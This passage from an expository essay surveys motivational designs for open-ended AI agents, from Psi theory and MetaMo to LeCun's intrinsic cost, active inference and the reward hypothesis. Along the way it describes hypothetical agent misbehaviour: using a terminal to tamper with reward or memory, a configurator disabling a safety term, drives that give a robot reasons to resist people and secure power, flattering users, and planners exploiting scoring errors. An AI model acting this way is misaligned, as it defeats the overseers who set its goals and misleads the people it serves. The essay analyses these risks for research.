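| Steady exploration | Acts at random 80% of the time for 2,000 steps | 0.510 |
| Decaying exploration | Starts at 80% and returns to 5% over 2,000 steps | 0.526 |
| Sophisticated loop | Judges how serious the anomalies are, then starts again or explores more | 0.567 |

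The sophisticated loop improved on ordinary Q-learning by about 7%. The simple loop helped after large changes but hurt after small ones, because it discarded everything it had learned about the grid even when only 19 and 21 had been swapped. The agent with steady exploration did worst overall, but in the last 2,000 steps it reached 0.70, compared with 0.60 for ordinary Q-learning. A longer experiment might therefore have ranked the agents differently.

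The loop can miss good news. If the −10 corner becomes valuable, an agent that has learned to avoid it has no expectation to violate. Even from a neighbouring square, it enters the corner by accident only 0.05 × ¼ = 1.25% of the time. The loop can also raise false alarms. Anderson and colleagues reckon that, leaving aside computing costs, it pays when

true alarms × average benefit > false alarms × average cost.

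The sensitive loop sometimes went through three or four policies in a single run. The sophisticated version ignored some repeated alarms and waited 2,000 steps after each response to give the response time to work.

*Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (2026) proposes a supervisor that restricts learning when the agent becomes unstable and gradually allows it again as stability returns. The 2006 loop does almost the opposite, making the agent explore more or relearn everything from scratch. Either response could be right, because an agent needs to learn about changes in the world but should put less trust in corrupt data. The supervisor can't tell from instability alone which of these it is dealing with.

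### Needs that compete

A supervising process has less to do if the agent already has reasons to move on. Minsky remarks that if people reacted to things without regard to their current goals, they would get stuck at every light switch, turning it on and off. In the psychologist Dietrich Dörner's Psi theory, an agent's current goal comes from its most pressing needs. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach turned the theory into a computer architecture called MicroPsi and explained it in *Principles of Synthetic Intelligence* (2009).

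The needs fall into three groups. Bodily needs include fuel, water and freedom from damage. The main social need is for affiliation, and signs of acceptance from others satisfy it. The cognitive needs are certainty, which rises when the agent's predictions come true, and competence, which rises when its actions succeed. Each need has a set point and produces an urge that grows with the distance from it. A decrease in an urge produces a pleasure signal, which works as a reward, and an increase produces a displeasure signal.

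The agent also considers its chances of success. In a simplified version, it multiplies the strength of each urge by the probability of satisfying it. An urge for fuel of 0.6 with a 50% chance of success scores 0.30, while an urge for certainty of 0.4 with a 90% chance scores 0.36, so the agent explores before seeking fuel.

An agent with competing needs can also get stuck switching between them. Halfway between fuel and water, it might step towards one, then find the other slightly more urgent and turn back, repeating this until it ran out of both. Psi theory prevents this with a selection threshold, a bonus for whatever the agent is already doing. With a bonus of 0.1, an agent already on its way to fuel would score 0.40 for continuing and would not turn aside to explore. But if the threshold is too high, the agent persists with a hopeless task.

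The threshold is one of several modulators, settings that affect how the agent thinks rather than what it wants. Others control how readily it acts and how much detail it considers. In Psi theory, emotions are largely patterns of these settings. An agent in danger may act quickly, consider little detail and check its surroundings often, which resembles fear. The modulators partly serve as a supervising process because they adjust the agent's thinking, but they don't check whether its needs are good ones.

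Dörner's group tested the theory with simulated robots that had to find supplies on an island and compared their behaviour with that of people playing the same game. Such comparisons can show that competing urges produce recognisably human behaviour, but they are weaker evidence of whether the needs would keep a much more capable agent learning.

### Why making yourself hungry doesn't pay

An agent that gets reward for eating might seem to have a reason to make itself hungry first. In 2014, Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin published a theory of reward in which this doesn't pay. They describe the body's condition by a list H of internal levels, such as energy and temperature, and define a drive D(H) that grows as these levels move away from their set points. The reward for an action is

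r = D(H before) − D(H after)

Suppose energy is the only need and D is the square of the distance from its set point. A meal that raises energy from 4 units below the set point to 3 units below gives a reward of 16 − 9 = 7. The same meal gives 1 − 0 = 1 if the agent is 1 unit short, and 0 − 1 = −1 if it is already at the set point. The reward for food therefore depends on how much the agent needs it.

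Without discounting, this reward is exactly a potential-based bonus with potential −D, so any closed loop earns zero. With discounting, the total reward becomes

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

where D₀ is the drive now, D₁ is the drive one step later, and so on. Maximising reward is then the same as keeping the discounted sum of future drives as low as possible. For example, if an agent with γ = 0.99 lets its drive rise from 0 to 10 and removes it at the next step, it earns −10 + 0.99 × 10 = −0.1. Starving before a feast costs a little instead of paying.

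This result depends on counting increases in drive as negative rewards. If a designer rewards eating but doesn't penalise hunger, the agent gains 9.9 from the same cycle, much as the bicycle gained from riding towards the goal and then away again.

Drive reduction also gives an agent nothing to work for once all its needs are at their set points. In the formula, an agent that starts with D₀ = 0 can never earn more than zero, and it earns zero by staying as it is. Open-ended learning therefore requires needs that recur. Hunger recurs naturally. The needs for certainty and competence can recur if the agent's levels of both fall whenever it has had no recent successes, but then the designer has to decide what counts as a success.

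### OpenPsi and MetaMo

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his colleagues adapted Psi theory for OpenCog, an open-source project aimed at AGI. Their version, OpenPsi, computes urges and modulators and uses them to choose actions. In 2011 they described using it to control a character in a virtual world.

*A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026) proposes a version of this design for agents that talk with people. It replaces bodily needs with needs such as competence, affiliation, legitimacy and reducing uncertainty. At each turn, the agent estimates its needs, adjusts its modulators and appraises the situation, then generates and scores possible responses. After acting, it evaluates the outcome and learns from it. Such an agent could take shortcuts, such as flattering its user to satisfy its need for affiliation.

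MetaMo, a framework that Ruiting Lian and Goertzel published in 2025, addresses what happens when an agent starts changing its own needs, which OpenPsi barely covers. In MetaMo, goals and modulators form a single motivational state. An appraisal process updates this state in response to events, and a decision process chooses actions. The framework sets mathematical conditions on the two processes together, so that small changes in the situation have limited effects and the agent's motivation stays within bounds. New goals are supposed to enter gradually.

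Related work shows what such limits can guarantee. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, considers goals about how an agent's other goals may change. Some aim to keep the top-level goals fixed, and others let them change at a controlled pace. He expects an open-ended agent to need a mixture, because it has to preserve itself and also grow beyond what its earlier versions could understand. The mathematics relies on contraction mappings. An update T is a contraction if, for any two sets of goals x and y,

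distance between T(x) and T(y) ≤ c × distance between x and y

for some fixed c below 1. Repeating the update then leads to a single stable set of goals.

Suppose an agent's weight on curiosity starts at 0.9 and moves a fifth of the way towards 0.4 at each update, so that c = 0.8. The weight falls to 0.8, then 0.72, and is about 0.45 after ten updates. The changes are smooth and get smaller each time. But a weight that starts at 0.1 also ends up at 0.4. The theorem guarantees that the goals settle at the same point whatever starting values the designer chose. The designer therefore has to get the end point right, and a self-modifying agent must not rewrite the update in a way that breaks the condition.

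MetaMo's mathematics is much more developed than its testing. Its code is on GitHub, according to *About MeTTaMo (Motivational framework)*. Coinlive, reporting an announcement by Goertzel's company SingularityNET, describes the demonstration as a conceptual application to an online research assistant. Such a demonstration doesn't show that the limits would hold in a learning agent. A useful experiment would let a learning agent revise its goals thousands of times, under pressure to drift, and compare it with an agent that had the same needs but no limits.

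### A drive-based agent in the four rooms

Suppose an agent has needs for energy, certainty and competence. Each can fall at most 1 unit below its set point, and D is the sum of the three shortfalls. There is a charger in the corridor.

The random screen repeatedly defeats the agent's predictions and lowers its certainty, so it learns to leave Room 1. It does better at the panel. If competence falls by 0.01 per step and any successful action restores 0.1, one press every ten steps keeps competence at its set point. Solving a puzzle would restore the same amount, but it takes at least ten steps and the attempt may fail. Unlike an agent that maximises empowerment, this one gains nothing from extra control once it is satisfied, but it still has no reason to enter the workshop. It recharges, presses a setting now and then, and otherwise does nothing.

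The designer could count only new skills as successes. The panel would then stop restoring the agent's competence after 16 settings, and the agent would have to go to the workshop instead.

The terminal is harder to deal with. The formula for total reward implies that an agent that doesn't use the terminal can never earn more than its starting drive, which is at most 3. Using the terminal still earns 100, so a drive-based agent that plans for reward has even more to gain from it than AIXI did. If the terminal could only alter the agent's readings of its needs, the incentive to use it would be smaller, because perfect readings are also worth at most 3. But an agent whose energy gauge always read full would stop going to the charger and eventually run out of power.

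The agent could also have a watcher that interrupts any activity after 50 steps without a new kind of result and blocks it for the next 200 steps. The agent would then leave the panel after about 66 steps, 16 to try every setting and 50 with nothing new. It could stay in the workshop as long as it mastered something new every 50 steps, though the watcher would interrupt a puzzle that needed 60. If the watcher counted each pattern on the screen as a new result, it would never interrupt the agent there, but the agent's need for certainty would still lead it away.

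The watcher also interrupts an agent at the terminal, but the agent could avoid this by spending one step in 50 on some trivial novelty, and it would still keep about 98% of the terminal's reward. The metacognitive loop would do no better. Three unexpected rewards of 1 count as only a minor anomaly under its scoring rules, so the agent would explore more for a while, find nothing better and return to the terminal, whose rewards it would then fully expect.

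### Who supervises the supervisor?

A supervising process that can make mistakes may seem to need a supervisor of its own. Minsky accepts this and suggests that a C-brain could watch the B-brain, and so on. Another level can catch some errors, such as a B-brain that keeps interrupting useful arithmetic, but it won't catch errors caused by information that all the levels lack, such as which results matter. Minsky also warns that the whole system might become unstable if the A-brain and B-brain watched each other too closely.

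Lenat stopped the regress with protected code. This prevents rules like H59 from changing the safeguard, but any mistake in the protected code stays there until a person corrects it. Alternatively, the program could be allowed to revise everything, including its supervisor. Eurisko could modify its own control code, but Lenat reports that its attempts always led to bugs. A Gödel machine would allow such changes only with a proof.

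Anderson and colleagues would keep the supervisor small. They expect a limited number of general responses, such as exploring, starting again or asking for help, to cover most problems. A small supervisor is easier to inspect, and it can check its own work. A dialogue system from the same research programme monitors whether its repairs are working and changes strategy if they aren't. This catches repairs that fail by the system's own measure, but it doesn't reveal whether the measure itself is wrong.

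Somebody outside the system has to check the measure. Lenat did this for Eurisko by reading its rules and deleting the bad ones. Although he had written the program and had full access to it, he could not tell at first why H59 scored so well, and he investigated only because its rating was so high. A rule that assigned itself slightly less credit might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

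## LeCun's architecture and active inference: minimising a cost

Lenat protected a small part of Eurisko's code from the program's own rules. The computer scientist Yann LeCun applies a similar idea to a whole agent, whose world model and habits can change while the function that measures its discomfort stays fixed. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) calls this function the intrinsic cost. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed, so minimising cost is the same as maximising reward.

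Active inference, a theory the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed to explain the brain, also has an agent minimise a quantity. The theory starts from the observations the agent prefers rather than a reward.

### The modules

According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, the design has six modules:

- Perception turns sensor signals into an estimate of the current state of the world.
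- The world model fills in what the sensors miss and predicts what a series of actions would lead to.
- The actor proposes actions and improves them.
- The short-term memory stores past and predicted states together with their costs.
- The cost module gives every state a single number, which is high for pain and low or negative for pleasure.
- The configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

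The cost of a state s has a fixed part and a learned part:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost and TC is the trainable critic. Each is a weighted sum of smaller terms, for example

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + …

The intrinsic terms are the agent's drives. For a robot, LeCun suggests discomfort from excessive force, heat or a low battery, and pleasure from standing up, affecting the world, meeting new situations and being with people. The configurator sets the weight of each term, so the agent can focus on different things at different times.

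The critic learns to predict later intrinsic costs. It takes a stored state from time τ and the intrinsic cost from a later time τ + δ, and adjusts itself to reduce

[IC(s at τ + δ) − TC(s at τ)]²

If a robot's battery always runs low 50 steps after it enters the basement, the critic learns to give the basement a high cost even when the battery is full. In *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), Dawid and LeCun compare changes in the critic to the influence of culture, norms and other people.

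The world model learns mostly by self-supervised learning, which means predicting hidden parts of the input from visible parts. Dawid and LeCun estimate that this provides millions of bits of information per sample, compared with a few bits from a reward. An encoder turns each observation into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a predictor predicts the next embedding instead of every pixel. LeCun calls this a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It lets the encoder leave out details that nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move.

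### One planning cycle

Suppose a robot with a low battery is standing in a corridor. The perception module estimates the current state, and the cost module records a discomfort of 4. The actor proposes walking to the workshop. The world model predicts the next three states, which have intrinsic costs of 5, 6 and 7. For simplicity, the critic scores only the last state in this example. It adds 20 because the workshop has no charger, bringing the plan's total cost to 38.

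The actor then revises the plan. The modules are differentiable, so the actor can calculate how a small change in each action would change the total cost, without acting in the real world. The final plan is to walk to a charger, with costs of 5, 6 and 1 and a critic's estimate of 3, for a total of 15. The robot takes only the first step of this plan. It stores the states and their costs, makes a new observation and starts again.

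Engineers have long used a similar method, model-predictive control, with models they wrote by hand. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent has to act to find out what reward it will get. LeCun's agent has its own cost function and can apply it to states it has only predicted, so it needs fewer dangerous experiments.

Planning is slow, and because the agent has only one world model, it can plan only one complex task at a time. LeCun therefore has the agent learn habits from its earlier plans, so that it can act quickly without planning again. For long tasks, a higher level of the world model plans in broad steps, and each step becomes a condition for the level below to satisfy. The configurator has to find the right subgoals, but LeCun leaves open how it would learn to do this and calls it the most mysterious module.

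### Why the intrinsic cost stays fixed

LeCun keeps the intrinsic cost fixed because a changeable one could cause "a kind of behavioral collapse" or an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviour. The agent learns by lowering its cost, so if learning could also alter the cost function, the easiest way to lower the cost would be to make the function return a low number for every state. With a fixed function, the critic can still be wrong, but new intrinsic costs keep correcting it.

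The configurator weakens this protection because it can change the weights. If it sets a safety term's weight to zero, the term stays the same but no longer affects anything. LeCun suggests allowing only simple weight changes for the intrinsic terms, since anything more complex could make the drives and safety guardrails hard to control. But setting a weight to zero is a simple change, so this restriction would still allow it.

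LeCun also rules out external modifications. That would stop an intruder from corrupting the cost function, but also stop the designers from correcting a mistake in it.

### What would make the agent care about people?

The intrinsic cost determines the agent's ultimate goals, but LeCun's paper gives no formula for any of its terms. Steven Byrnes argues in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that nobody knows what code to write for it.

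Some of the drives on LeCun's list would give the agent reasons to resist people. A robot that dislikes an empty battery, and foresees that people might not recharge it, has a reason to secure its own power supply. Pain and curiosity create similar reasons. Leaving these drives out would not help much, because the agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and even an agent that only wanted to design a better solar cell would find power and resources useful.

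LeCun's list also includes social drives, such as enjoying praise and disliking other people's pain. Byrnes tries to turn them into a program. In his version, people score each frame of the robot's video from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether anyone nearby is joyful or in pain. A neural network learns to predict a weighted average of the scores. The designer then freezes the network and makes it part of the intrinsic cost.

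To illustrate what the scores leave out, Byrnes describes a robot that straps people to beds and gives them heroin until they thank it. The network might score this high for company, joy and praise, and zero for pain. He does not present the example as a forecast.

Better questions might rule out the heroin, but the planner would still search for whatever they missed. The frozen network can misjudge scenes unlike those it was trained on, and the critic can misjudge plans unlike anything the agent has done. These errors matter more when a planner is choosing between plans, because it keeps the one with the best score. If one plan in 10,000 gets a very high score by mistake, a planner that examines 100,000 plans will find about ten such plans. In another of Byrnes's examples, a robot edits films and discovers that certain textures make its network report extreme happiness.

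Byrnes believes that LeCun's sketch would almost certainly lead to agents that want to kill people. He also makes a weaker claim, that nobody has proposed an intrinsic cost that gives us strong reason to expect anything better. His argument supports the weaker claim well, but the stronger one also depends on how capable the agent becomes and which errors its planner finds.

He doesn't think the problem is hopeless, since people are sometimes kind and something in the brain must produce that. He guesses that the brain's version of the intrinsic cost would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of pseudocode, but thinks nobody knows what they are.

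### A fixed cost that reads changing features

One reader objected that LeCun's intrinsic cost takes as input the states that perception and the world model produce, not raw video, and that these states might distinguish a happy person from a drugged one. Byrnes accepted that this could reduce the network's errors in new scenes. But people would then have to label internal states that they can't interpret. He also noticed that the modules producing these states keep learning, so their features change, even though the cost function that uses them is supposed to stay fixed.

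Suppose feature 17 is high when someone smiles, and the intrinsic cost falls as feature 17 rises. If later training changes feature 17 so that it responds to bright light instead, the same cost function will lead the agent to seek out sunny rooms.

Training for good predictions does not necessarily prevent this. Arnez and Gomez-Villa (2026), in *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy*, cite a theorem that, under certain conditions, JEPA training recovers the world's hidden variables only up to a rotation. If an embedding has one number for smiles and another for light, a quarter turn swaps them and flips the sign of one, and the predictions can be just as good. Rotation preserves the distances between states, so it doesn't affect a planner that only measures its distance to a goal, but a cost function that uses the first number would now respond to light instead of smiles.

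A reader replied that a fixed module is one that learns very slowly, each time engineers release a new version. The rest of the agent could also learn more slowly, so that its critic and the people overseeing it could keep up with changes in the world model. The reader thought the agent's high-level features might have to stay nearly constant over any five-year period. That could keep the cost function meaningful, but it would severely limit open-ended learning.

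A designer could instead compute the cost from the features of a frozen copy of the original encoder. Those features would keep their meaning, but the cost would not reflect anything the agent learned to recognise later.

### Preferred observations instead of reward

Active inference has no separate reward. The agent has a model that assigns a probability to every possible observation, and the surprise of an observation o is −log p(o). The agent can reduce surprise by changing its beliefs to fit the world or by acting to make the world fit its expectations.

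Surprise is usually too hard to calculate, so the agent minimises an upper bound on it, the variational free energy:

F = D[q(s), p(s)] − E[log p(o | s)]

Here p(s) is what the agent predicted about the hidden state s, and q(s) is what it believes after the observation. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the belief has moved from the prediction. The last term measures how well the new belief explains the observation, so the agent looks for a belief that explains the observation well while staying as close as possible to its prediction.

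To choose a plan, the agent has to consider observations it hasn't made yet. It gives each plan an expected free energy:

G = −E[log p(o | C)] − expected information gain

The distribution p(o | C) gives the probability of each observation if the agent's preferences C were met. The first term is therefore low for plans that probably lead to preferred observations. The second term lowers G for plans the agent would learn from. The agent picks the plan with the lowest G.

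Suppose an agent gives solved puzzles a preferred probability of 0.8 and unsolved ones 0.2. The cost is then 0.32 bits for a solved puzzle and 2.32 bits for an unsolved one. The agent can try a familiar kind of puzzle, which it knows it solves 90% of the time, or a new kind, on which its method either always works or never works, with equal probability. One attempt at the new kind would show whether the method works, giving the agent 1 bit of information.

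| Plan | Preference term | Information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzle | 0.9 × 0.32 + 0.1 × 2.32 = 0.52 | 0 | 0.52 |
| New puzzle | 0.5 × 0.32 + 0.5 × 2.32 = 1.32 | 1 | 0.32 |

The agent tries the new puzzle. If the method fails, the agent has nothing more to learn from that kind of puzzle, the G for that kind rises to 2.32, and the agent goes back to familiar puzzles.

With preferred probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the familiar puzzle scores 0.68 and the new one 2.33, so the agent never tries the new kind. The balance between learning and getting results depends on how extreme the preferences are, which the designer has to choose.

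### The dark room problem

One objection to active inference is that an agent trying to avoid surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing would be easier to predict. LeCun's design could have a similar problem if its only drives were pain and hunger, because an agent that acts only to reduce its drives has nothing to work for once they are satisfied.

Friston discussed the problem in 2012 with Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark, and replied that surprise depends on what kind of creature the agent is. People expect to eat, move around and meet others, so a long stay in the dark is surprising for a person, even if each moment is predictable. An agent in a dark room can be nearly certain that the next moment will be dark. But if its preferred distribution gives darkness a probability of 1 in 1,000, each dark step still has a surprise of about 10 bits under that distribution.

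Critics charge that this hides a reward in the prior, and some algebra supports them. Take any reward function r(o) and define

p(o | C) = e^r(o) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With natural logarithms, −log p(o | C) = log Z − r(o). Since log Z is the same for every plan, minimising the preference term is the same as maximising expected reward. A reward of 1 for a solved puzzle and 0 for an unsolved one becomes an "expectation" that solved puzzles are about 2.7 times as likely.

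This expectation also can't be updated like an ordinary belief. Suppose the agent got its figure of 1 in 1,000 by counting one dark observation among its first 1,000, and it keeps counting. After 1,000 steps in the dark, the figure is 1,001 in 2,000, and another dark step carries only 1 bit of surprise. After 9,000 steps, it carries 0.15 bits, and the agent no longer has much reason to leave the dark room. To prevent this, the designer must protect the preferences from experience, much as LeCun protects the intrinsic cost.

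I would therefore accept the charge as far as the preference term goes.

 

Evolution could have given an animal its prior, but a machine's prior has to be written by somebody, who then faces Byrnes's question about what to put in it. Arnez and Gomez-Villa note that critics often call Friston's general principle unfalsifiable. One reason may be that, with a suitable prior, the pursuit of any reward can be rewritten algebraically as the avoidance of surprise.

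The information term gives a separate answer to the dark room problem that doesn't rely on a hidden reward. Like Schmidhuber's agent, an active inference agent soon has nothing left to learn in the dark, so even without preferences it would leave for a room where it could still learn something.

### LeCun's planner in terms of free energy

In July 2026, Arnez and Gomez-Villa connected the two designs mathematically. Current JEPA planners usually receive a picture of a goal. They encode it as an embedding z_g and look for actions whose predicted embedding z ends up close to it. To translate this into active inference, Arnez and Gomez-Villa give the agent a bell-shaped preference around the goal:

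p(o | C) ∝ exp(−‖z − z_g‖² / 2σ²)

The negative logarithm of a Gaussian preference centred on the goal, with standard deviation σ, is the squared distance to the goal divided by 2σ², plus a constant. The planner's goal cost is therefore the preference term. This derivation reverses the algebra used for the hidden reward.

Some planners also use several predictors and measure how much they disagree. Disagreement is a rough measure of what the agent could learn about how the world works. With suitable scaling, the full formula is

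G = goal cost − disagreement − variety of future states + constant

The variety term is the entropy of the states that a plan would lead to, minus a constant for noise. No current JEPA planner computes this term, so Arnez and Gomez-Villa conclude that the planning cost of these systems equals expected free energy without it.

The result assumes a small, fixed amount of noise in the encoder, which real JEPA models don't have. It also assumes that the embeddings follow a bell curve of equal width in every direction, and a training method called SIGReg pushes them towards that shape. Without some such pressure, the encoder could give every observation the same embedding, which would make prediction perfect but useless. The proof checker Lean has verified the algebra for the goal cost and the missing term.

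The disagreement term fits less well. In the formula, disagreement lowers G, so the agent should seek out situations that its predictors disagree about. But PLDM, the planner the paper matches to this term, adds disagreement as a penalty, and the paper doesn't explain the change of sign. A penalty makes sense for a robot that has a job to finish and needs reliable predictions, but in an agent that is supposed to keep learning, it discourages the experiences that the agent would learn most from.

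### What planning experiments found in 2026

If Byrnes is right, a planner will find and exploit errors. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *CriticJEPA* for errors in a world model's predictions. Their planner guided a simulated robot through a maze, adjusting its planned actions up to 90 times to reduce the predicted distance to a subgoal. They then reset the simulator and carried out the plans to see how far from the subgoal the robot actually ended up.

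The first 10 adjustments reduced the real error from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 adjustments it was 23.4, although the predicted error had kept falling. The gap between predicted and real error had grown from 8.6 to 16.7, so most of the extra planning had lowered only the predicted error.

The same world model was still useful for choosing among plans it had not helped to optimise. In each of 300 states, the researchers gave it eight plans from one source and carried out all eight. Choosing at random would find the best plan 12.5% of the time.

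| Source of plans | How often the model picked the best | Real error of its choice | Average gap between prediction and reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long gradient search | 12.0% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recorded movements from similar states | 27.0% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| A network trained to propose plans for the goal | 22.0% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

The model ranked recorded movements most accurately, but those movements weren't aimed at the current goal, so even its good choices ended far from it. In the test with repeated adjustments, picking the best of 100 plans from the proposal network gave a real error of 20.2, lower than gradient search achieved at any number of steps tested.

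In these tests, plans were scored by their predicted distance from the goal. That distance can be a poor guide, for example when the goal is just behind a wall. In *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models* (2026), Destrade, Bounou and colleagues, including LeCun, trained something closer to the critic in LeCun's architecture. They shaped the embeddings so that the distance between two states reflected the discounted number of steps needed to get from one to the other.

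In a room with a wall and a door, the best version raised planning success from 0.55 to 0.71 when the agent took small steps, and from 0.89 to 0.96 when it took large ones. In random mazes, success rose from 0.54 to 0.63, but that is only about seven more successes in 80 mazes. Training the encoder for prediction at the same time made the results worse, which is a problem for a design meant to use one set of features for both purposes.

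Better predictions don't guarantee better plans either. In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Cheung and He (2026) continued training a JEPA model on a block-pushing task. The first extra pass through the data cut the model's one-step prediction error by 32% and raised planning success from 90.0% to 94.4%. The error kept falling over the next four passes, but success hardly changed. Across the 15 versions saved during all five passes, the correlation between error and success was −0.010.

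When the block started in places with little training data, success was 89% after the first pass and 87.5% after the fifth, so the task had not simply become too easy. In a different environment, success fell by 0.7 percentage points when prediction error was cut by 93%, a change far too small to distinguish from chance. The tests couldn't reliably detect changes smaller than about 4 to 7 points, so they may have missed small benefits. But an agent rewarded for learning progress could have kept collecting reward for those later passes while its planning stayed much the same.

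The experimenters supplied the goals in all of these studies, which tested world models and planners. The results provide little evidence about whether LeCun's drives would keep an agent learning or whether a configurator could manage those drives.

### Both designs in the four rooms

Suppose LeCun's agent gets an intrinsic cost of −1 for each puzzle it solves and −u for each step on which it has an observable effect. Having observable effects is one of the drives on LeCun's list. At the panel, the agent can get a cost of −u at every step. In the workshop, if only solved puzzles count as observable effects, it gets −(1 + u) every ten steps. It therefore prefers the workshop only if u is below 1/9.

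The configurator could lower u once the agent had nothing more to learn from the panel. LeCun suggests that the configurator's job may resemble self-monitoring, but a useful self-monitor would have to learn when to lower u, and the paper doesn't explain how.

The random screen is less of a trap if the encoder leaves out the exact pattern, because every moment in Room 1 then looks much the same. However, the pressure that prevents all embeddings from becoming identical also makes the encoder more likely to keep such differences. Whether a curiosity drive would hold the agent there depends on the relative strength of these two effects.

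If the terminal could rewrite the intrinsic cost, the agent would have little reason to use the terminal, because it judges plans by its present cost function, as the repaired planner of Everitt and colleagues does. The memory is easier to attack. Suppose the terminal fills the memory with false records of very low costs in Room 4. The intrinsic cost function is intact, but the critic learns from the records, so one accidental visit could be enough to bring the agent back. This resembles H59, which raised its rating by editing Eurisko's list of discoverers. One of Byrnes's readers pointed out more generally that physically protecting the cost module isn't enough if an agent can alter its senses or memories.

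Suppose the active inference agent's designer makes a solved puzzle k bits more probable than any other observation. The workshop is then worth at most k/10 bits per step, apart from what the agent learns there. If the only information the agent counts is about how things work, it soon gains nothing from the screen and can gain only 64 bits from the panel. It then moves to the workshop and, unlike Schmidhuber's agent, has a reason to keep solving puzzles it has mastered.

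With the term that JEPA planners lack, a planner would choose the workshop only if k were above 80, because the screen produces 8 bits of variety at every step. This means the designer would have to make a solved puzzle about 10²⁴ times as probable as anything else to keep the noisy TV problem from returning.

This agent doesn't receive a reward number, so it has no reason to use a terminal that only sets one. But if the terminal can show it a picture of a solved puzzle at every step, and the agent's preferences concern only what it sees, Room 4 is worth k bits per step to the agent, ten times as much as the workshop.

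## Silver and Sutton's agents: reward taken from the environment

An active inference agent needs someone to specify what it should prefer to observe. David Silver, who led the work on the game-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, think the world already offers plenty of signals that can serve as grounded rewards, such as exam results, heart rates and profits. They also think that an agent pursuing such a reward in a rich enough environment would have to become intelligent to get it.

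### One reward, many abilities

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, proposed that perception, language, memory and all the other abilities of an intelligent agent serve the maximisation of reward. Sutton was one of the four authors. The argument has four steps:

1. The natural world is so complicated that even a simple reward is hard to get. To avoid hunger, a squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose hiding places, remember them and mislead other squirrels about them.
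2. An agent that gets as much reward as possible must therefore have all these abilities, even if nobody set out to provide them.
3. Many other rewards would demand similar abilities. An agent that earned +1 for every round pebble might have to learn about tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and eventually found a pebble-collecting company.
4. An agent that keeps learning by trial and error will acquire any ability its environment repeatedly demands. A powerful enough learner in a rich enough environment could therefore become an AGI.

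The fourth step is a conjecture. Silver and colleagues do not guarantee how fast an agent would learn, and they accept that learning would fail in some artificial environments. Their best evidence is AlphaZero, which received a reward only at the end of each game and still discovered new openings and strategies in Go. They acknowledge that a board game is far narrower than the world an animal lives in.

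The worm-eating bird shows why the fourth step is uncertain. In the earlier paper, which Satinder Singh also worked on, a bird rewarded only for eating did much worse than one that moved at random. *Reward is enough* acknowledges in a footnote that an agent's internal reward may differ from the designer's goal.

The argument also depends on the environment having no shortcut to reward. If the pebble collector can change the counter that records its pebbles, it can increase its reward without knowing anything about tides.

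### What a single number can't express

An agent that collects pebbles could be very intelligent and still be no use to anyone. To get useful behaviour, the designer needs a reward that expresses the task, and some tasks have no such reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved this in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) for Markov rewards, the standard kind, which depend on the current state and action but not earlier ones. They defined a task as a set of acceptable policies. A reward captures the task if all the acceptable policies earn the same return and every other policy earns less.

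One task that no Markov reward captures is to move across a grid always in the same direction, whichever direction that is, when the state records only the agent's position. A smaller example shows why. An agent presses a left or right button in state A, moves to state B whichever button it pressed, and presses a button again. The task is to press the same button twice. Let a_L and a_R be the rewards for the two buttons in state A, and b_L and b_R the rewards in state B. Then

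(a_L + γb_L) + (a_R + γb_R) = (a_L + γb_R) + (a_R + γb_L)

The left side is the sum of the two acceptable policies' returns, and the right side is the sum of the two unacceptable policies' returns. If both acceptable policies earn V, the unacceptable ones also total 2V, so they can't both earn less than V.

The designer can solve this problem by having the state also record which button the agent pressed first, and then rewarding a repeat. But Abel and colleagues found that tasks with no suitable reward are common. They drew sets of acceptable policies at random in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even if no single reward works in all of them. This matters for an AGI because its designer can't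 know in advance every environment it will work in.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when a Markov reward exists. The designer's preferences must satisfy five axioms. Four of them are the usual axioms of rational choice, such as the requirement that preferences never run in a circle. The fifth requires that the value of an experience t followed by a history h take the form

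u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

where the discount γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and may depend on the experience. An earlier experience can therefore make the designer care less about what follows, but it can't reverse the designer's preferences. The two-button task breaks this axiom, because the designer prefers left in state B after a left press and right after a right press.

Goals with a strict limit can break another of the axioms, independence. Suppose a taxi company wants the fastest service that causes, on average, at most one accident per million trips. A fast route causes two and a slow route causes none, so the company prefers the slow route. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the taxi takes the chosen route or a third route that causes no accidents. With the fast route, the average is now one accident, which the company allows, so it prefers the fast route, a reversal that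 independence rules out.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply to Silver and colleagues, who had suggested that a single reward could combine several objectives by weighting them. A weighted sum can miss a good compromise. Suppose one plan scores 10 for safety and 0 for speed, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 and 4. If the weights add up to 1, the third plan always gets 4, while the better of the other two gets at least 5, so no choice of weights would select the balanced plan, even if the designer prefers it.

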